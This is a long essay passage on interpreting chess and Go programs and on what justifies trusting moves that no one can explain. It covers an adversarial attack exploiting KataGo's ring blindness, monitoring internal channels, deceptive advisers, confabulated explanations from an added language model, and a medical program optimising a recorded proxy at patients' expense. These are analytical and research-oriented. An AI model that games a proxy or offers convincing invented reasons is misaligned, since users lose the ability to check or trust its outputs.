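1. AlphaZero searches a position. The researchers record the line it prefers and several lines it rates lower.
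2. They look for a short list of weights that gives the activations a higher total along the preferred line than along the others. (If the plan is to avoid something, the total should be lower.) They treat this list as a candidate concept.
3. They find other positions that fit the same weights and use them to train a second program. They keep the concept only if this program then improves faster at playing such positions.
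4. They discard concepts that the activations from human games can account for as well as those from AlphaZero's games.

The researchers chose which layers to search by counting the independent directions in which the activations varied, using 17,184 positions. AlphaZero's games varied in more directions than grandmasters' games at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and at layer 23, which belongs to the policy network. One weakness of the novelty test is that it compares the two sets of games using AlphaZero's own activations. An idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could also look new.

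In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried such puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves, and all four improved. The sample was small, and practice may account for part of the gain. The score also measured how often they chose AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who learned a mistake from AlphaZero would still have scored well.

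The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given a rule. Schut and colleagues say these concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, and they describe the one behind the queen move only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". Experts therefore seem able to learn an idea from the program even when nobody can put it into words.

### Looking ahead without search

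Leela Chess Zero normally looks ahead by searching, but its policy network plays well even without search. Jenner and colleagues asked whether that network computes future moves internally. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line, and kept the about 22,500 that the main network solved and a weaker Leela network did not.

In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

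The version of Leela they studied is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this by a method called *activation patching*:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and note the probability it gives the right move.
2. They alter the board slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the network's choice changes a lot but the weaker network's hardly does. They run the network on this board too.
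3. They run the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replace the activations of a single square with those from the altered board.
4. They measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

In the middle layers, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50 percent to about 37 percent.

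The researchers also found a route the information takes. Transformers use numbers called attention weights to control how much information passes from one square to another, and Leela has about 1.5 million of them. Zeroing the single weight that links the second move's square to the first move's would cut a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also correctly predicted the second move's landing square 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

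This is stronger evidence than a probe alone can give, because changing the activations changed the output. But it comes from difficult tactical puzzles that the network had solved, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or that they know exactly how it does so. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

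### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a network with a working look-ahead mechanism often doesn't play the move that mechanism finds. They used a *logit lens*, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into move probabilities as though the later layers had added nothing. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

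The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate, and 87 percent involved a sacrifice. In 68 percent of the puzzles, the network ultimately chose a quiet move. Yet patching and probing gave much the same results as on puzzles that Leela solved, so it seems that the look-ahead worked and later layers overrode its result.

Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously missed and failed 129 it had solved.

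With the same shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the shift must do more than uncover answers the network had already found. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a network that plays more boldly will solve more of them for that reason alone. A preference for safety is still a plausible cause of the forgetting, but it probably explains less than 71.7 percent of it.

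The network plays better with its last layer, even though that layer makes it forget the solutions to some puzzles. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without its last layer 1670. Search also corrects many of the last layer's errors. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value network rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the policy network's preferred move, and with enough visits the full program found the solution.

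### The ring seen from inside

Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo for the cause of its trouble with ring-shaped groups. They compared three pairs of nearly identical positions, where only one position in each pair contained a complete ring. They built one pair by hand, took the second from a game between a team member and KataGo, and based the third on one of the adversary's games. The positions in the second pair differed only in the colour of one stone.

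Each layer the researchers examined has 256 *channels*, and each channel has one activation for every point on the board. The two positions in a pair produced fairly similar activations at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though less clearly in the third, where the ring was safe. As a control, they moved one stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

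Wang and colleagues also compared nine versions of the network, two of which had trained on positions with rings. That training had changed the same channels at layer 26. But the newest version differed from the older ones well before layer 26, most clearly from about layer 21. They therefore caution that the channels at layer 26 may reflect the problem rather than cause it. They suggest that changing these channels directly might make KataGo more robust, but don't report trying it.

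This analysis would probably not have revealed the weakness before the attack. Layer 26 alone produces more than 92,000 activations for each position, and an inspector would have had no reason to compare a ring with a broken ring. The researchers learned about the weakness only after training the adversary. If somebody had suspected rings earlier, KataGo's conflicting evaluations of the same pairs of positions would have exposed the fault without anyone looking inside the network.

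The other methods would probably have missed it too. McGrath's probes test only for concepts on a list, which would have had to include rings. Schut's method treats the lines that the program prefers as the good ones, so it is poorly suited to finding where those preferences are wrong.

Now that the weakness is known, a watcher program might be able to use the channels. If they reliably respond to rings, the program could warn the user when to distrust the win rate. It would raise some false alarms, because the channels also respond to safe rings. It would also need different channels for each new network, since training doesn't put the same information in the same place every time.

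### Knowing everything the program knows

Daniel Filan, an AI-safety researcher, challenged other researchers to a much more ambitious goal, which was to know everything about Go that the best Go program has learned. The best public program at the time was KataGo. Researchers could build a program that was easier to understand, as long as it was as strong as the best one available. Anyone who fully understood a program that had since been overtaken would get a "silver medal".

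He chose Go partly because a player has to plan, so it isn't enough to identify the patterns a network recognises. Someone who met the challenge could write a new program that plays just like the original without copying its weights. They could also predict how the original would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as copying each of its moves on the opposite side of the board.

People can partly answer that last question. Wang and colleagues, who discussed such weaknesses with KataGo's creator, David Wu, report that programs usually come across a good move that spoils the symmetry, though copying sometimes wins. This answer comes from experience with how the programs play, not from reading their networks.

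One of several objections readers raised to the challenge was that much of a program's knowledge may have no shorter form. If a network judges a position by adding up 20,000 features with particular weights, the only reason for those weights may be that they predict the winner well. A chess tablebase is an even clearer case, since understanding how a computer built it doesn't let anyone play the ending perfectly.

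Others objected to the word "know". A person can move an arm without knowing how to build one, and a network may likewise play well without holding any beliefs about Go. On this view, losing a training game does nothing but change the weights slightly, and there is no further knowledge to extract. Filan doubted this, especially for programs that search, because they do use a model of the game.

One reader proposed replacing "know" with a test of whether someone can predict every move the program makes. But anyone could pass by running a second copy of the program. If the rules banned computers, a person would have to play at least as well as the program and make the same mistakes, which is harder than beating it.

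A more modest version of the challenge would require only a system that correctly answers any question about what the program knows. Nobody would have to keep all the answers in mind at once. Even a tablebase would qualify, because it shows whether White wins in any position it contains. One reader pointed out that people would still have to ask the right questions. Before 2022, someone could have used such a system for years to ask what KataGo knew about openings, ladders and endgames without thinking to ask about rings of stones.

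### From a concept to a sound move

Suppose a researcher had AlphaGo's weights and used a probe to find that, just before move 37, the network represented some of White's stones as weak. This would show that the information was there, but not that the network used it to choose the move. Leela's forgotten puzzles are a reason not to assume that a network acts on what its layers contain.

The researcher could then alter the activations that represent weak stones. If the network's evaluation of move 37 fell, the idea of weak stones would have helped cause the original evaluation. But AlphaGo chose the move because of what its search found in later positions, so she would have to repeat the test on many of those positions.

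Even if all these tests succeeded, White's stones might not have been weak. A researcher who fully understood how KataGo misjudges rings could explain why it failed to defend its endangered stones, but its move would still lose the game.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, a researcher can connect what happens inside the network to why the move is sound. Patching shows that Leela's choice depends on h4, and anyone can confirm, using only the rules of chess, that Black has to capture the knight and that the rook then gives mate. But Jenner and colleagues needed to know the winning line beforehand to tell which square to examine. Nobody has such a line for a quiet move like move 37, so a researcher would have to guess which ideas to look for and would have no proof to compare them with.

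## Grounds for trusting a program that gives no reasons

Nobody has proved that AlphaGo's move 37 is sound, and looking inside its network would not show whether it is. Go players still follow programs' advice every day, and most of them would play worse without it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what justifies this trust, and some have argued that people should insist on programs they can understand.

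### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In 1997 a spectator who could not predict Deep Blue's next move could still be sure that it would beat an amateur. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose suggestion led to Deception Chess, named this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and an editor replied that no one could write it.

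*Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's move could play as well as Deep Blue, simply by making that move. A weaker player therefore has to be unsure about the moves. He can still be confident about the result, because he knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves by searching for a win. A thought experiment separates the two:

1. Before each move, a spectator gives every legal move a probability of being the one Deep Blue will play.
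2. An imaginary program called RandomBlue draws its move by lottery, using the spectator's probabilities.
3. On any single turn, the spectator expects the same moves from both programs. But he expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it.

If RandomBlue plays a move that the spectator thought very unlikely, he assumes that the random draw produced a bad one. But if Deep Blue plays the same move, he assumes that it is better than he realised, because Deep Blue rated it above all the moves he expected. By this reasoning, the strangeness of move 37 was not evidence that it was a bad move.

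Whether to trust a program's strange move depends on how often it plays strange moves that are unsound. Suppose it plays a strange but sound move 10 percent of the time and a strange unsound one 0.1 percent of the time. Then 99 percent of its strange moves are sound. If it plays strange unsound moves 5 percent of the time, only 67 percent are. A spectator can't tell from the move itself which error rate applies.

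A beginner watching KataGo fail to defend an endangered ring of stones might have wrongly assumed that the program had calculated further ahead than he had. If Murray Campbell's account is right, Kasparov's team made the same mistake when it looked for a deep plan behind a rook move that came from a bug.

### A winning record and a single move

ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against professionals is good evidence that it would beat them again, but 20 games are too few to estimate its win rate precisely. A program with a 14 percent chance of losing each game would still win 20 in a row about one time in 20.

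The record is much weaker evidence about individual moves. Suppose a program plays 125 moves a game and each move has a 1 percent chance of being unsound. About 72 percent of its games will then contain at least one unsound move. The program can still win all of those games if its opponents make more mistakes than it does or fail to exploit its mistakes, as happened with ELF OpenGo's mistakes in ladders.

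Errors may also cluster in rare positions. Suppose one position in 10,000 contains a ring of stones in danger of capture, and the program errs in half of those positions. These errors add only 1 in 20,000 to its overall error rate, which few tests would be precise enough to detect. But a player with such a ring on the board needs to know that the program errs half the time in those positions.

### Reliability without understanding

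Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation that nobody can follow. They start from Paul Humphreys's idea of *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result, and essentially opaque if no human could know them all. KataGo's search is essentially opaque, since nobody could work through thousands of runs of its neural network by hand.

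*Computational reliabilism* holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The theory is adapted from Alvin Goldman's general theory of justified belief. Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine, which will probably make another good cup tomorrow if it made one today, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck.

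In Goldman's theory, a believer needs no evidence that the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek do ask for evidence, because a simulation can fail for hidden reasons. For example, its random-number generator may produce numbers that aren't random. They name four sources of such evidence, and each has a counterpart in Go:

| Source | Counterpart in Go | Weakness for a single move |
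|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking the code, and testing moves against exact solvers | Exact answers exist for few kinds of position |
| Robustness analysis | Comparing programs with different designs | The programs may share a fault |
| History of successes and failures | Match results | The position may be unlike those in the record |
| Expert knowledge | Professionals' opinions | Professionals are weaker players than the program |

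They consider expert knowledge alone a weak source and verification a stronger one, but they don't measure either. They also require each source to be reliable in turn, and admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

Robustness analysis can mislead badly in Go. Researchers using this method look for results that hold when a model's structure changes, not only its settings. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer changed its structure, but the program still misjudged rings of stones. A researcher who didn't know the right answer could have taken the agreement between the two versions as confirmation that their judgement was correct.

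Philosophers have long challenged Goldman's followers to explain how to decide which process produced a belief, a difficulty known as the generality problem. The same move can be described as "KataGo choosing a move", which is a reliable process, or as "KataGo choosing a move when a ring of its stones is running out of liberties", which is an unreliable one. Before 2022, nobody knew that the second description mattered.

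Humphreys himself objected that an error can be statistically insignificant but serious. If a face-recognition program used by the police identifies one innocent person as a criminal, its average accuracy hardly changes, yet Humphreys thinks that one error is reason enough to stop calling the program reliable. He also held that people can justify a mathematical proof in a way they can't justify an algorithm's output. Durán explains in a reply that this is because mathematicians can and often do survey their proofs.

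A low error rate is a better reason to trust KataGo for someone who uses it to win games than for someone who wants to know whether move 37 was sound. The player can accept losing a game to a rare blunder, but the error rate doesn't show whether move 37 was one of the errors.

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* adds that people affected by a system can't responsibly assume its results are correct, because an error may have moral and legal consequences. They have to assess the evidence of its reliability. For a KataGo user, this includes learning about the program's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

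In later work, Durán extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general and contrasted it with transparency, the approach of trying to justify a result by showing the algorithm's inner workings. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of an application to medicine, too, transparency can contribute to trust but isn't a sufficient reason for it.

Some philosophers think that trust requires something beyond reliability, such as goodwill, a debate that Durán also reviews. People rely on a bridge, but they trust a friend and feel betrayed if he lets them down. A Go player only needs to rely on KataGo, though motives matter when an adviser may want the player to lose.

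### Taking someone's word for it

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to fewer than 2,000 cases and had a computer check them all, which no mathematician could do by hand. Some objected that the proof amounted to "the computer says so", and asked how accepting it differed from believing a theorem because a great mathematician vouches for it.

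An essay that Tymoczko (1986) reprinted in an anthology explores this question through a story set on Mars. A genius named Simon proves many theorems in the usual way. Later he begins to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. The other Martians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but his prestige is so great that they accept all his results, with "Simon says" as the justification.

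Tymoczko didn't think "Simon says" was a legitimate method of proof. He argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form, but is acceptable because there is evidence that computers are reliable. He concluded that a well-designed experiment fills a gap in the four-colour proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace the dispute that followed over whether a computer-assisted proof is a proof or an experiment.

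"The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" imagines Simon, a Martian mathematician whose results others accept on his word. There is less reason to trust KataGo's quiet moves than Simon's results in one respect, because Simon says that he has a proof, while KataGo chooses its moves without one. Appel and Haken's computer also had a proof behind its result, since it checked every case needed for the four-color theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier replaced that check with one inside a proof assistant.

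The Martians could test Simon on the theorems they reconstructed, as researchers test programs on positions that an exact solver can handle. But those were probably his easier theorems. If his error rate rises with difficulty, a perfect score on them is weak evidence that he is right about the theorems only he could verify. The same doubt applies to a Leela network that almost never errs with four pieces on the board.

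In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, who called it "like a god of Go". In *AI knows best* (2017), the physicist Stephen Hsu wrote that people would have to learn to trust such systems without understanding why they are right. He similarly tells his children that when they disagree with him, he is probably right. He tries to explain his thinking to them, but he suspects that in Go people might not understand even a detailed explanation. He expects the same in genetics, where thousands of genes can act together and there may be no short explanation of why one combination works better than another.

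Hsu's argument supports following the program, but not necessarily believing that its move is sound. Suppose each hard position has one sound move and five equally tempting bad ones, and that a human errs in 20 percent of these positions and a program in 5 percent, independently. They disagree in about 24 percent of positions. When they do, the program is right about 80 percent of the time, the human about 17 percent, and neither in the rest. The human should therefore follow the program, but with less confidence than usual, because the disagreement lowers the chance that its move is sound from 95 percent to about 80.

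Ke had gone further after earlier games, writing that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." AlphaGo's wins showed that it played better than people, but not that it had reached that truth either.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, had argued against this kind of deference decades earlier. Researchers usually wanted machine learning to make a program's information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) considered the further requirement that the user be able to understand the information.

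His best-known example came from the chess ending of queen against rook, which masters regard as a win for the queen. Two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against a complete table built by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs. The table's defence repeatedly moved the king and rook apart, which looked wrong to them, but it held out far longer than they expected.

Michie (1985) reports that Berliner and Day were upset and wanted an explanation. Neither the program nor its author could provide one, and the answer was always "It's in the table." Michie thought the program lacked a conceptual interface, a way to share its knowledge in chess masters' terms, such as goals, risks and tactical ideas. A suitable answer might have been that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge.

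The idea of a *human window* places such programs on a scale. According to van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, a program could play this ending in four ways:

1. It looks up each position in a table of about four million entries, which takes a lot of memory and almost no calculation.
2. It searches the full game tree, which takes little memory and an enormous amount of calculation.
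3. It sorts positions into classes by their features and has a rule that gives the move for each class.
4. It breaks the ending into smaller goals, such as driving the king to the edge, and searches only far enough to reach the next one.

A table entry gives a move without showing how it helps to force mate, so a person can't learn the reason for the move from it. Nobody can follow the millions of lines in a full search either. Programs of the third and fourth kind can fall within the window of what people can understand, because they use a manageable number of concepts and amount of calculation.

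Van Emden and Vellino also argue that such programs, which mix table lookup with search, should need the least expensive computer, because shrinking the table or shortening the search takes more and more effort near either extreme. They find it curious that concepts meaningful to people should save money.

That argument is hard to apply to Go. KataGo has tens of millions of weights and examines thousands of positions, both too many for a person to follow, and nobody has built an understandable program of the same strength. A player who accepted Michie's demand for an understandable program today would have to use a much weaker one. Most players prefer the stronger program, which is reasonable if they want good moves more than reasons.

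Michie's warning also applies more strongly to KataGo than it did to Thompson's table. The strange moves Berliner and Day faced were certain to be right, as are the long tablebase wins that no grandmaster understands. A KataGo user can't tell whether a strange move is brilliant or a mistake, and shares no concepts with the program that would let them ask.

### What would count as an explanation

Park (2022), in *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, tries to find such concepts in the programs' design. He distinguishes *abduction* (forming hypotheses) from *inference to the best explanation* (evaluating them), and likens AlphaGo's policy network to the first and its value network to the second.

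In one position from AlphaGo's 2015 match against Fan Hui, the policy network gave a 60 percent probability to a natural move at the bottom of the board and 35 percent to an invasion of the corner. But the value network scored the invasion highest and the natural move very low. An observer could say that AlphaGo had considered the natural move and then rejected it.

AlphaGo used one network to predict moves and another to estimate who would win, and its successors merged the two. As a thought experiment, Park asks whether DeepMind did this deliberately to make its programs harder to explain. In DeepMind's own test, the merger made move predictions slightly less accurate but improved the estimates of who would win. It also made AlphaGo about 600 rating points stronger, enough to score roughly 97 percent against the older version. Park rejects the accusation because the merged network still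 performs both functions, but he thinks researchers who want explainable programs should consider separating the networks again.

Separate networks would probably add little. KataGo's merged network still produces priors and values as separate outputs, so its users see the same two kinds of number that AlphaGo's team saw, and neither gives a reason for a move. The loss of accuracy is also doubtful evidence that the network is worse at forming hypotheses, because the test measured how well it predicted human professionals' moves, and a program may predict them less well because it plays better.

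Park more usefully suggests that explaining involves three parties, with x explaining y to z, so the same win-rate graph may explain a move to one player but not to another. He cites Attila Egri-Nagy and Antti Törmänen, who find a program's variations most useful when a human could have had the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence. More often, they say, the program's choice rests on a judgement of the whole board that is hard to put in human terms.

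General theories of explanation give different verdicts on a Go move:

- Carl Hempel held that explaining something means deriving it from laws and starting conditions. A proof tree would explain in this way why a move wins, but move 37 has none. The program's full calculation would explain why it chose the move, but no human could follow it.
- James Woodward held that an explanation shows what would have made a difference. A KataGo user can move one stone, run the program again and see whether its choice changes. This helps to explain the choice but doesn't show that the choice was sound.
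- Peter Lipton emphasised contrast, or why this rather than that. A user can play the move he preferred and let the program reply until the position falls apart.
- Philip Kitcher held that explanations unify many cases under one pattern. Go proverbs do this, but a list of variations doesn't.

Players most often try to understand a program's move by comparing it with an alternative. Someone who doesn't understand a chess program's solution to a puzzle tries his own idea, finds that a bishop blocks it, and then understands the solution. This works well when the refutation is short, but answering one question about a quiet Go move may take a whole game and lead to more questions. The player also has to work out the general lesson himself, as with a tablebase.

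### When human experts invent their reasons

Asking a program for reasons may seem unfair if people make theirs up. Brent expected that programs able to explain themselves would use an auxiliary network only to produce explanations. He suspected that human brains work in much the same way, and that people explaining an intuition mix inference with confabulation, meaning reasons invented in good faith.

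A developer could add a language model to KataGo that comments on its moves. The comments might have nothing to do with why KataGo chose those moves, but a player could still check them, as he can check a professional's claim about a ladder. Even an invented reason, which reveals little about how the speaker chose a move, can therefore be good evidence about the position if someone checks it.

A convincing but false reason can do harm, because the listener may stop checking. Human experts can mislead people this way too. The threat of punishment, which Brent saw as one reason to trust them, helps only where others can detect the mistake. Others will notice if a surgeon operates on the wrong knee, but almost certainly not if a Go professional recommends a quiet move that loses by half a point. Nobody can punish KataGo, though its developers do repair faults that others demonstrate.

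### Why games are a favourable case

Most of these grounds for trust are stronger in Go and chess than they would be elsewhere:

| | Go and chess | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and completely known | Biology is only partly understood, and diseases change |
| Result | Clear when the game ends | May take years and have other causes |
| Repetition | Anyone can replay a position thousands of times | Nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point |
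| Possible actions | Legal moves only | Effects can reach far beyond the intended one |
| Cost of an error | Usually one game | Possibly a life |

Fixed rules limit the damage a program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but he knows it won't knock the board over. An AI system that can send messages or run other software has no such boundary, so a user who can't foresee its actions may also be unable to foresee what they will affect.

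Games are easy to repeat, so researchers can measure a program's reliability and search for its weaknesses. The adversary that beat KataGo needed about a million games. A hospital couldn't expose a million patients to a diagnostic program's worst advice, and tests on old records show only what happened under the treatments that doctors chose.

Because a game has a clear result, the program also has almost exactly the same goal as its users, which is to win. In medicine, a program may instead learn to predict something that is easier to record, such as what a doctor wrote in the file. It could then score very well on its own test and still be bad for patients.

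In his exchange with Brent, Gary Snethen thought that people couldn't yet rely on unexplained answers in medicine, finance or law enforcement, even if they believed the program was right more often than an expert. He thought the stakes in those fields were too high and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits.

Even in Go, these advantages mainly help people judge players rather than individual moves, since the result of a game doesn't show which moves were sound. Chess tactics are easier to judge than quiet Go moves because punishment for a mistake often follows within a few turns.

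### How players use advice they can't explain

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of millions of professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that professionals played better and made more new moves after superhuman programs such as AlphaGo appeared. This suggests that people can benefit from advice that comes without reasons.

The study used a Go program to measure quality, so it couldn't have detected an error that professionals had learned from programs. A Go teacher who re-examined the data in 2026 found that all the improvement came before move 60, where players can repeat sequences they have memorised from programs. He inferred that players copy moves without understanding them well enough to continue on their own. The pattern also fits a reader's alternative explanation, that openings are where programs have produced the most knowledge people can use.

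The same teacher described an online Go school where he began working in 2020. Its practice league had no prizes or ratings, yet he estimates that about half the students secretly used a program in at least one game, and that one in ten did so habitually. Some were curious about a difficult move and looked at the program already open on a second screen. Others didn't want to look incompetent and played only moves that the program rated within a few points of the best.

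He was most surprised that the students said they kept control of their play and that the program helped them express their own ideas. He thinks they were mistaken, because a player who is shown a move gets no practice in finding it, even if it then seems obvious. People who suspected an opponent of cheating could make the same mistake. They checked the game with a program, came to see its moves as natural, and decided that a human could have played them.

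These are one teacher's impressions, which he presents as anecdotes, not proof. He also had to infer who had used a program from their moves and from private confessions. But the mechanism he describes is plausible and would affect honest players too. A player who reviews a game by agreeing with KataGo's choices can easily mistake recognizing a good move for understanding it. Players would learn more by reviewing their own finished games, deciding where they went wrong before looking at the program's answer, and then playing out their alternatives against it.

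Shin Jin-seo's win in the second game in Seoul is evidence for both sides. He played a long prepared opening, and the opening is where memorised advice helps most. But much later he cut KataGo's large group in two, and no opening study could have shown him how to do that.
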